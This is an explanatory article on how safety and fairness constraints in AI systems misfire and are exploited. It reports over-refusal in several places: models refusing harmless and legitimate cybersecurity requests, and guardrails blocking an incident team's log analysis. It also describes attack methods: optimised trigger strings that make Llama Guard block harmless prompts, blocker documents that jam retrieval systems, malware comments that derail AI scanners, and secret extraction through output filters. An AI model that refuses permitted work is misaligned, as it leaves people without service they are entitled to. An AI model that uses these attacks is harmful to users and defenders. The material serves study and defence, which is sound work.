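# How attackers exploit the safety and fairness constraints of AI systems

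## Safety and fairness constraints, and how they go wrong without an attacker

Many AI systems work under constraints, which are rules, trained habits or mathematical conditions that limit what a system may output or decide, for the sake of safety or fairness. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help with nerve agents, a filter may block a message before it reaches the chatbot, and a bank's credit model may have to accept applicants from two ethnic groups at similar rates. A constraint misfires when it acts where its purpose gives no reason to, or acts against that purpose. An attacker who controls part of what the constraint reads, learns from or reacts to can deliberately cause a misfire. Depending on the system, harmless users may lose service, a scanner may miss malware, a classifier may discriminate against a chosen group, or accuracy may fall.

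In a jailbreak, the better-known attack on a safety constraint, a user gets past the constraint to obtain something it forbids. An attacker who exploits a constraint instead wants it to take effect. Such exploits build on weaknesses that constraints have even without an attacker, which show in how developers make them and how often they fail in ordinary use.

### How a language model learns to refuse

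A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then on examples of the conduct they want. Refusal comes in at this later stage, in a process they call safety alignment. In the simplest version they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until a refusal becomes the likely answer to such a request. They also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, to keep the model from refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training tries to make small as a weighted sum:

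total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

The loss is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Raising α, a number between 0 and 1, makes the model harder to misuse but less reliable at other tasks. Some developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic rule scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

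Refusal training leaves a fairly simple trace in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. When they added this difference to the activations during harmless requests, the models refused those too. Google's Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. In these models, at least, shifting the activations far enough in one direction caused refusals even when the request was harmless.

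### Guardrails and their two kinds of error

A guardrail is a separate classifier or filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs. It supplements the model's own refusal training, and developers can retrain it without changing the model. A guardrail doesn't have to end the conversation when it flags something. On Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for example, a guardrail that flags a biology question sends it to a less capable model, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

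A refusal looks much the same to a user whether it comes from training or from a guardrail. Most refusals in security work now come from guardrails. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models whose weights are private and traced 5,586 of 5,614 refusals to the provider's filters or to an automatic switch to another model.

A guardrail can err by treating something harmless as harmful (a false positive) or by letting something harmful through (a false negative). A typical guardrail computes a score for each message and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose most harmful messages score above 0.6 but a few score 0.45, while most harmless messages score below 0.3 but a few score 0.5. With the threshold at 0.6, the guardrail misses the harmful messages at 0.45. Lowering it to 0.4 catches them but also blocks the harmless messages at 0.5. As long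 as the scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

Developers often decide how many false positives they can accept, then measure how much protection they get at that level. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic guardrails so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A better classifier can reduce false positives and improve protection at the same time. The first version of this system refused 0.38% of real traffic, while its successor flagged 0.05% and held up better against people paid to break it.

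False-positive rates vary a good deal around averages like these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% for the first version of its classifiers on one set of chemistry exam questions and 26.05% on a harder, expert-level set. That guardrail would wrongly block a working chemist far more often than the average user. The effects can also differ between groups of people. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, warns that content filters are often too quick to flag material about marginalised groups.

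Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that a single missed request could contribute to a biological weapon, while a wrongly blocked one takes some of a user's time and leaves them with a weaker answer. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a safety margin. In August 2026 the company rewrote the guardrail's rules, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology interventions in its tests, though it kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. Trained refusals involve the same tradeoff. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

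### Fairness constraints

Fairness constraints apply to classifiers that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or an interview. They restrict the rates at which a classifier accepts members of different groups, and three are standard. Demographic parity requires that the classifier accept members of all groups at the same rate; the difference between the groups' rates is the demographic parity gap. Equal opportunity requires that it accept qualified members of all groups at the same rate. Equalized odds adds the requirement that it accept unqualified members of all groups at the same rate.

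A hypothetical lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups shows how the three differ. Here, a "qualified" applicant is one who would repay the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 12 (30%) | 7 (10%) |
| All accepted | 60 (60%) | 31 (31%) |

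The lender satisfies equal opportunity, since it accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. It fails equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant from group A is three times as likely to be accepted as one from group B. It also fails demographic parity, with a gap of 29 percentage points. To close that gap by lending more to group B, it would have to accept 29 more people there, but only six of the remaining applicants are qualified. At least 23 of the new loans would go to people who will not repay. It could instead accept fewer people from group A, but after rejecting the 12 unqualified applicants it now accepts, it would have to reject good borrowers.

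When a developer imposes such a constraint, the training procedure searches for the most accurate classifier that meets it, usually within some tolerance. The procedure estimates these rates from its training data, including the records of who belongs to which group and who turned out to be qualified. Errors in those records therefore change which classifiers the procedure treats as meeting the constraint.

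### How attackers reach a system

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker only needs access to a source the developer collects data from, such as public web pages or user feedback, and not to the model itself.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The planted behaviour can be a refusal.

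Prompt injection is an attack on a model after training. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow them because its developer's instructions and the outside material arrive in the same stream of text. Some malware authors similarly put text in their files to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse them.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This lets the model use current or private information, but it also lets anyone who can add a document to the collection put text into the model's input.

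### Harmless requests that models refuse

Constraints also go wrong without an attacker. The most common failure is what researchers call over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. One of their examples is a harmful request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Most of the request is harmless, including asking for help, creating a video, and endorsing a product. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal, these harmless parts become associated with refusal along with the deceit. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

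To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing only the harm. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They then gave refusal training to a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose refusals other developers had removed. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. Afterwards, with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4%. Rewriting the requests in steps to be less and less like the originals lowered the rate to 45.4%. With α at 1, the rates were 100% and 96.4%, but this is weaker evidence because a model that trains only on refusals may refuse almost anything. In a separate test on Llama 2, the model's internal activations were closer to those for the refusal triggers on harmless questions it refused than on questions it answered.

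Developers usually fill the harmless half of the training mix with general instructions, which look nothing like the harmful half. Xue and colleagues propose filling it instead with harmless examples built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers, so that the model has to learn what separates harmless requests from harmful ones. After training with 248 such examples, the Llama 3 model refused 5.4% of database questions, compared with 99.1% after training with about 22,000 general instructions. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. Protection weakened slightly, as the share of requests that got past refusal rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one set of harmful requests.

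These gains should be discounted somewhat. The comparison model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which suggests much cruder training than any commercial product receives. The paper describes refusals as falling below the original model's level, but none of its figures for ordinary fine-tuning show this. The original model refused only 16.8% of the dangerous-looking requests. All the models were small, and refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The account of how triggers form seems better supported than the size of the improvement.

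A second explanation concerns the training steps. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured these gradients in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Gradients from harmful examples pointed in much the same few directions, so their effects added up, while those from harmless examples scattered. For a harmless request that looks harmful, the combined gradient from the harmful examples was closer to the gradient for refusing the request than to the one for helping with it. Training can therefore move a model towards refusing such a request even when the request itself is correctly labelled.

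Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of refusing a request minus the log-probability of answering it helpfully. They split the effect of one small training step into the part that acts along the shared refusal directions and the part that acts elsewhere. The margin grows if the first part is positive and outweighs the second. Their remedy removes the shared refusal directions from the updates for look-alike requests and leaves the harmful examples unchanged. A second training term pushes the internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. They report up to 14% relative improvement in over-refusal over the next-best method, with slightly better safety. Their account of how correct labels can fail to prevent refusal complements Xue and colleagues' account of which features of a request attract it.

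### Security work that resembles an attack

Over-refusal does the clearest practical harm in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers discuss the same things in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate defensive requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, together refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused the most, at 19.5%, and Llama the least, at 6.6%.

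The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, because the figures compare different requests rather than two wordings of the same one, although Campbell and colleagues call the neutral requests semantically equivalent. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (locking down a computer's configuration) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

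Saying that the work was authorised did not help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or similar context, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When a request had both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, the rate reached 50.0%. It is more telling that refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the requests were rewritten to remove the claims but keep the tasks unchanged. One explanation Campbell and colleagues offer is that jailbreakers pose as security researchers so often that models have come to treat the claim as a warning sign.

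The models' refusals tracked the meaning of the whole request more closely than the presence of particular words. A statistical predictor given only whether a request contained attack words or authorisation phrases did little better than chance at predicting refusals, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. This is roughly what one would expect if models trained to refuse harmful examples also refuse requests with similar meanings. The measured refusal rates are probably too high, however, because on a sample of 200 responses the automatic detector counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%.

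Newer models still refuse safe requests. Saebo and colleagues asked models to explain the known flaws in 430 programs and security challenges, and to produce a proof of concept (an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real) and a working exploit for each flaw. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. When explanations and low-risk proofs of concept are counted as safe, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

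How many of these refusals are mistakes depends on where one draws the line between safe and risky requests, and pairs of expert ratings fell on the same side of that line only 82% of the time. All five models refused every request for a proof of concept, as a developer might well intend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused almost nothing else, but Claude Opus 5.5 also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw in source code. Those refusals are harder to defend as policy, because Anthropic says its Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 models should let users search for vulnerabilities in source code.

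Stating a context for the request had mixed effects this time. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added an unverified opening line about a lab assignment, a security team, a client's penetration test or a benchmark. Opus 5.5's acceptance of safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. Three models hardly changed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests.

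In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to use leading commercial language models to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' guardrails blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face does not suggest that the intruder wrote those commands to provoke a refusal, but an attacker could provoke one deliberately by leaving similar text where a defender's model will read it.

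## When a constraint becomes an attack surface

In computer security, an attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can affect a system. A safety or fairness constraint becomes part of it when three conditions hold:

1. An attacker can influence what the constraint reads, learns from or reacts to.
2. The constraint's firing or shifting harms someone or helps the attacker, in a way that its purpose does not call for.
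3. The surrounding system accepts the constraint's action as correct.

An attack is the deliberate use of such an opening.

A constraint fires when it acts on a particular case, as a guardrail does when it blocks a message. It shifts when the boundary it sets changes for all later cases. Suppose a lender accepts 24 of 30 qualified applicants from group B, or 80%, and the same share from group A. Someone then adds ten false records of "qualified" group B applicants whose features resemble those of people the lender rejects. The measured acceptance rate in group B drops to 24 of 40, or 60%. A training procedure that has to equalise the two rates will change the classifier to close a gap created by the false records.

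### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a travel site's chatbot answers questions about hotels by searching guests' reviews, and a guardrail checks each review before the chatbot reads it. A hotel owner posts a review of a competitor and includes refusal-triggering text, which is text that someone places in an input to make a model or guardrail refuse. Whenever a traveller asks about the competitor, the search retrieves that review, the review triggers the guardrail, and the site replies that it can't help. Some of those travellers then book the owner's hotel instead.

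If the chatbot read only descriptions by the site's own staff, the rival would have nowhere to put the text. If the rival could put it only into their own conversations with the chatbot, the guardrail would still fire, but nobody else would lose an answer. If, whenever the guardrail fired, the site left out the suspicious review and answered from the others, travellers would still get their answers.

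The guardrail is the same in all three variations. Testing a guardrail on its own therefore can't show whether it is vulnerable to this kind of attack, because that also depends on who can write to its inputs and what the product does when it fires. A system can accept a constraint's action without an explicit approval step, as when a malware scanner treats a model's refusal to examine a file as "nothing found".

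A formal version for language models appears in the work of Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They write the safeguard as a function f that returns 1 for a request it classifies as unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each request joins the user's own prompt, u, to a template, t, which the user's software adds automatically. The attacker looks for an altered template t′, an altered safeguard f′, or both, such that for every harmless prompt u:

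f(u + t) = 0, but f′(u + t′) = 1

The formula describes a safeguard that lets every harmless prompt through before the attack and blocks every one afterwards. That is the attacker's ideal, but blocking only some prompts would still do damage. An attacker can alter the template, which changes what the safeguard reads, or alter the safeguard itself by changing its training data. The formula doesn't include the surrounding system's acceptance of the safeguard's decision because Zhang and colleagues assume that their server refuses every request the safeguard flags. It also leaves out fairness constraints and people who change their own behaviour to suit a rule, both of which the three conditions cover.

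### How these attacks differ from similar problems

Zhang and colleagues write that a jailbreak exploits a safeguard's false negatives, while their own attack exploits its false positives. A single attack can both evade a constraint and exploit one. For example, malware authors can evade a scanner by making its language model refuse to read their code.

An attacker can also deprive people of a service by overloading its servers with too many requests, or with requests that take too much computation. This is usually called denial of service, and Zhang and colleagues use the same name for their attack. To a user, an overloaded server may look much like a wave of refusals. But adding capacity helps only with overload, because a server whose guardrail has misfired already had the capacity to answer.

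Over-refusal harms people even when no attacker has shaped the input. *The safety penalty*, a blog post from Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes analysts having to do the work by hand when a model won't unscramble a piece of malware or explain how an exploit works. This takes time that a team in the middle of an incident doesn't have.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is less clear-cut. The intruder's commands set off the guardrails, the providers' systems treated the refusals as correct, and the refusals helped the intruder, if only by making the staff find another model. All three conditions were therefore met, so the guardrails were an attack surface, although there are no reports that anyone used them deliberately.

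Honest adaptation to a rule isn't an attack either. A borrower who pays off some debt after learning that a lender counts it has influenced the decision in their own favor. But they have also become safer to lend to, and the rule exists to find such people. When many applicants adapt at once, they can still cause the system to violate a fairness constraint, even if none of them means any harm.

### Hard cases

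A burglar pulls the fire alarm in an office building. The alarm unlocks the doors and sends everyone outside, and the burglar walks in. Although it involves no AI, this is an attack of the kind defined here, because anyone can pull the lever, the empty building helps the burglar, and the doors unlock without anyone checking for a fire. The alarm may still be well designed. Keeping the doors locked until someone confirmed a fire would stop the burglar, but people might die in a real fire.

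**A stranger locks your account.** Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing the right one. A stranger who knows only your username can lock you out by typing nonsense, and this too meets all three conditions. The site can't distinguish the nonsense from real guesses, because both leave the same record. It could instead block the device that sent the wrong passwords, so that the stranger bears the consequences, but then an attacker with many devices could keep guessing.

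Suppose a marketplace hides any listing that draws ten complaints, and a seller arranges ten false ones against a competitor. This is an attack if the listing disappears automatically. If a moderator checks the complaints first and rejects them, the seller has only wasted the moderator's time. A moderator who approves whatever the software recommends gives no such protection, because the listing is still, in effect, hidden automatically.

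Now suppose the complaints are true because the competitor sells counterfeits. The seller still influences the rule and profits from the result, and the marketplace still accepts it. But the rule exists to hide counterfeits, so this is not an attack, however selfish the motive. Because of cases like this, the second condition counts only harms and benefits that the constraint's purpose doesn't call for.

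**An applicant games a published rule.** Suppose a lender accepts one group at a lower credit score to meet demographic parity. An applicant who falsely claims to belong to that group exploits the fairness constraint and meets all three conditions. An applicant who borrows money from a relative for a week to inflate a bank balance also misleads the lender, but this defeats the credit check instead, so it is closer to evasion.

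An applicant who moves to a neighbourhood that the lender uses as a sign of group membership is harder to classify. The applicant has told no lie, but is no more likely to repay than before. The definition leaves this case open because a lender, an applicant and a regulator could reasonably disagree about the constraint's purpose, and so about whether the resulting loan goes against it.

### Constraints that leak information by firing

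A constraint can also leak information when it operates. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023), an early and thorough study of this problem, examines the filters and other components that developers place around a model. These components create what the paper calls a privacy side channel when an attacker can probe them to learn significantly more about the training data, or about other people's queries, than the model alone would reveal.

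One example is a defence against attackers who send an image classifier many slightly altered copies of a picture until it gets one wrong. The defence stores a fingerprint of every picture that users submit and rejects any new picture that closely resembles an old one. It pools the fingerprints of all users, since an attacker could otherwise spread the copies over several accounts. As a result, anyone who wants to know whether another user has submitted a certain picture can submit it too and see whether the defence rejects it.

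Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with 1,000 pictures that stood in for users' queries and 1,000 that nobody had submitted. The filter rejected all of the first set and none of the second, so its responses distinguished the two sets perfectly. The attack works so well because the filter is accurate. It could fail only if the filter wrongly rejected a new picture, which the filter's designers had tried to make rare. Keeping a separate record for each user would prevent the leak, but attackers could then evade the filter by using several accounts. A website faces the same difficulty when it blocks devices instead of locking accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the filter could instead accept a random number of similar pictures before rejecting one, but they did not test this.

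Their other main example concerns language models, which sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. To prevent this, a developer can add a filter that compares the output with the training data as the model writes, and substitutes another word wherever the two would match. If a model with a perfect filter produces a passage, that passage can't have been in its training data. An attacker can also prompt the model so strongly that, without the filter, it would almost certainly produce a particular passage. If the passage still doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it, which means it was probably in the training data.

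Debenedetti and colleagues used this method on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with such a filter. They sampled changes made to a popular open-source project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could produce the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, but from only some of the earlier ones. They inferred that GitHub had last collected training data that month. The project was already public, so the test revealed no private code.

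The researchers also simulated a leak of private data. They built a filter of this kind for GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added 1,000 private keys (secret codes that give access to servers) to the text that the filter blocks. They did not train the models on the keys. By guessing each key piece by piece and observing what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The success rate was almost the same for models of very different sizes, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

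A real attacker would face more obstacles. The keys would have to be in the training data, the attacker would have to know how the secret text begins, and a provider might notice hundreds of thousands of odd queries. But training the model with differential privacy, the standard mathematical privacy guarantee, would not prevent the leak. It limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model, but does not cover a separate filter that checks outputs against the original data.

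These leaks are a borderline case because the copying filter blocks exactly the text it should, and no harmless user has to lose service. They still meet the three conditions. The attacker chooses what the filter reads and learns from its reaction, and the system passes on that reaction as the correct result. Disclosing the data is not part of the filter's purpose, and where the filter exists to protect privacy, the disclosure defeats that purpose even though each individual block serves it.

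### What a refusal reveals

A language model's refusals can leak information in a similar way. If a model refuses more often when code contains an exploitable flaw, each refusal is evidence of a flaw. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, which calls using this evidence "guardrail-based vulnerability discovery" and presents it as a source of warnings that defenders can interpret and act on. An attacker with the same code could presumably interpret the warnings too.

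The value of this evidence depends on how often the model refuses code without a flaw. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, 50 of which contain a serious flaw, and a model refuses to analyse 60% of the flawed files and 20% of the sound ones. It will refuse 30 flawed files and 190 sound ones. About 14% of the refused files contain a flaw, compared with 5% of all files. That would help someone decide where to look first, but most of the refusals would be false leads, and 20 flawed files would go unnoticed. If the model refused fewer sound files, its refusals would be more useful to attackers and defenders alike, just as a more accurate picture filter leaks more information.

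Real refusals also depend heavily on the provider. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, recorded refusals by the provider's safety system in 25.0% of runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of runs with Claude Opus 5. It recorded none with two OpenAI models or GLM-5.2. Opus 5's refusals were spread fairly evenly across the test's four settings, which varied the attacker's position and whether the agent could see the source code. Campbell and colleagues found that the wording of a request also matters. A person can use a word like "exploit" when asking about sound code. Anyone treating refusals as a sign of flaws would therefore need to compare them with the same model's refusals on similar code known to be safe.

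The same problem can affect secrets in a model's own instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports refusal behaviour that could help an attacker test guesses about such a secret.

Models sometimes leak a protected value while refusing to reveal it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested what models revealed when the value was already in their input. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 adversarial trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while declining the request, so a developer who counted every refusal as a success would have missed more than half of the leaks. Three of the nine configurations never leaked the value.

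### Four routes to a constraint

Attackers can reach a constraint through its input, its training data, the behaviour of the people it judges, or repeated retraining. Attacking through the input requires the least access when a system reads material from strangers. *GuardBreaker*, published on the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, discusses malware that derails AI analysis with a comment in its code, which malware authors can add because they control their own files. Tampering with other users' requests takes more work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a software flaw to edit the templates on a victim's computer, trick the victim into installing a malicious template, or take over one component of a larger agent system.

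An attacker might reach the training data by offering a poisoned dataset for download or by working inside a company that trains models for others. A backdoor requires tampering with both the training data and a later input, which must contain the trigger.

Strategic behaviour means that people change the features a classifier judges them on, which usually takes effort or money. Retraining creates an opening when a developer updates a constraint using people's reactions to the system's earlier decisions. An attacker then doesn't need to falsify records, because the system records what the attacker actually does and learns from it.

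| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who may suffer | What the attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A way to put text into something the constraint reads, such as a template, a review or a source file | Users who lose service; organisations whose scanner skips malware; people whose data a filter reveals | Disruption of a rival or an enemy; malware that escapes analysis; private information |
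| Training data | A way to add or change training examples, through public sources, user feedback, a shared dataset or an inside job | All users of the model, or only those whose input contains a trigger; members of a group that a classifier comes to treat unfairly | Refusals that last until someone retrains the model; discrimination against a chosen group; lower accuracy |
| Strategic behaviour | Control over one's own features or reports, and some knowledge of the rule | The organisation making the decision; applicants who lose a place to someone who gamed the rule | A better decision |
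| Retraining | Repeated influence on the reactions that the developer uses for updates | People whom later versions of the system judge or serve | A constraint that moves in the attacker's favour with each update |

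## Inputs crafted to make a system refuse harmless requests

The most direct way to make a system refuse harmless requests is to put text that triggers refusals into its input. An attacker can add the text to a user's request or leave it in a document that a retrieval system will later find. Researchers have tried both, and success has depended heavily on which model was attacked and whether the text made sense.

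### Short strings that set off a guardrail

In one version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues changed only the template and left the safeguard as it was (they also tried corrupting it through training data). To come as close as possible to blocking every harmless prompt, a search program looks for an added string, a, that makes this quantity as small as it can:

loss(a) = average of −log P("unsafe" given u + a) + w₁ × length(a)² + w₂ × similarity(a, a₀)

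The average is over a sample of harmless prompts, u, and it shrinks as the guardrail becomes more likely to call them unsafe. The length term favours short strings. The last term measures how close the string's meaning is to a₀, the openly harmful request the search starts from. These two terms make the string harder for a person to notice in a template, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much priority this gets.

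The openly harmful request already triggers the guardrail, but anyone reading the template would spot it, so in each round the program tries many small substitutions and deletions. It discards versions that no longer trigger enough refusals and keeps the one with the lowest loss. An attacker who has the guardrail's weights can calculate which substitutions are most promising. Otherwise, the program changes words at random and observes the outcome. The search usually ends with a short string of near-nonsense.

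When attackers had the model's weights, the attack worked almost every time. Strings averaging 30 characters, without special characters, made Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail model from Meta, block 97.4% of harmless prompts, which included general questions, maths problems and programming tasks. Banning a list of toxic words lengthened the strings to about 49 characters but did not make them less effective. The table gives success rates without either restriction, by the string's position in the prompt.

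| Model under attack | At the end | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, weights known | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, weights unknown | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, weights unknown | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, weights unknown | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The random placements matter less in practice because a template usually puts its text in the same place every time. Short prompts were easier to block than long ones, perhaps because the string then makes up more of the guardrail's input. Newer versions of Llama Guard were also more vulnerable. Across the seven settings Zhang and colleagues tried with known weights, the attack's average success rate rose from 75.5% on the original version to 93.2% on the third.

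An attacker without the target's weights could also craft a string on an open model and hope it works on the target. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to block 65.8% of prompts, but caused GPT-4o to block 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences, one that randomly perturbs the prompt and one that adds protective text to it. At best, these reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. They also badly weakened the guardrail, which then caught less than 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Inspecting the template is a better remedy. The planted string is in a file on the user's own computer, so someone who notices a run of odd refusals can find and delete it.

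### Why GPT-4o resisted

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it is a reasoning model, whose chain of thought is less affected by meaningless text. This seems wrong. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, while GPT-4o answers directly unless the prompt asks for steps. OpenAI sold its reasoning models separately at the time, beginning with o1. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run the obvious test, which is to compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

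Another possible explanation in their paper is that, without the weights, the search had trouble finding good substitutions and fell back on deleting words, which left short but weak strings. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's resistance, because the same kind of search still got about 85% of prompts blocked on Llama Guard 3. The models' different jobs may also matter. Llama Guard only has to label a text safe or unsafe, so one alarming fragment may be enough to change the label, whereas GPT-4o has to answer the prompt and can ignore an irrelevant fragment. If so, GPT-4o's resistance to nonsense is weak evidence of how it would respond to text that is relevant to the question and sounds like a good reason to refuse.

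### Harmful passages in retrieval systems

Attackers can supply such text through retrieval systems without accessing the user's computer. Even without an attack, harmful material among the retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measured this with the RAGRefuse benchmark. Each of its 2,970 samples pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, in patterns that range from all harmless to all harmful.

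Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test set, and Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, refused 4.7%. The Llama model's refusals rose with the number of harmful passages and were most common for chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled its refusal rate. The overall figure of 53.4% is a poor estimate of the effect of one planted document because it includes cases where every passage was harmful.

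Maskey and colleagues also credit reasoning for the more resistant model's results. But that model, Qwen1.5, is an ordinary chat model released before reasoning models were common, and lighter refusal training would explain its low refusal rate just as well.

Maskey and colleagues reverse an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues caused refusals by shifting a model's activations. They computed the average difference between the activations for harmless questions the model answered and those for harmless questions it refused, then added this difference while the model wrote its reply. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. But the main results don't show how many harmful questions the models still refused, and a method that suppressed all refusals would produce the same numbers. Maskey and colleagues also chose the method's settings using part of the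 test set, and they caution that it may fail on text that an attacker has crafted.

### Blocker documents

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies an attack called jamming. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document to the collection the system searches, so that the system stops answering a particular question. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. A refusal has an advantage over a false answer because readers can check a false answer, whereas models decline to answer so often that one more refusal attracts little notice.

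The attacker in the experiments can add and edit one document, ask the system questions and see its answers. They don't know which model the system uses and can't see or change other documents. They do know the exact wording of the question they want to block, which is realistic when, for example, a company runs a standard questionnaire over its records.

A blocker must be retrieved before it can prevent an answer. Retrieval systems typically convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and pick the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Shafran and colleagues therefore began each blocker with its intended question. The system retrieved over 97% of blockers for their intended questions and none for any other question.

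The rest of the blocker was a string of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program repeatedly replaced one token with random alternatives, asked the system the question with each version, and kept the version whose answer was closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. Unlike in the search that Zhang and colleagues ran, the attacker judged success by the system's written answer, and the other retrieved documents were still there to contradict the blocker.

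On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered. Some of these attacks aimed for a reply that the documents lacked the necessary information, which is not a safety refusal. Attacks that aimed for a refusal on grounds of harm succeeded 31% to 73% of the time.

Blockers made for one model seldom worked on another. They blocked at most 13% of questions on larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Shafran and colleagues also optimised blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. These blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but the samples are too small to rank the models.

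They also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Of three similar-sized models, Llama 2 7B was rated the most trustworthy on one benchmark and was the most vulnerable. A model trained to refuse more readily would plausibly be easier to push into refusing. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and rankings from other safety benchmarks didn't match the order of vulnerability.

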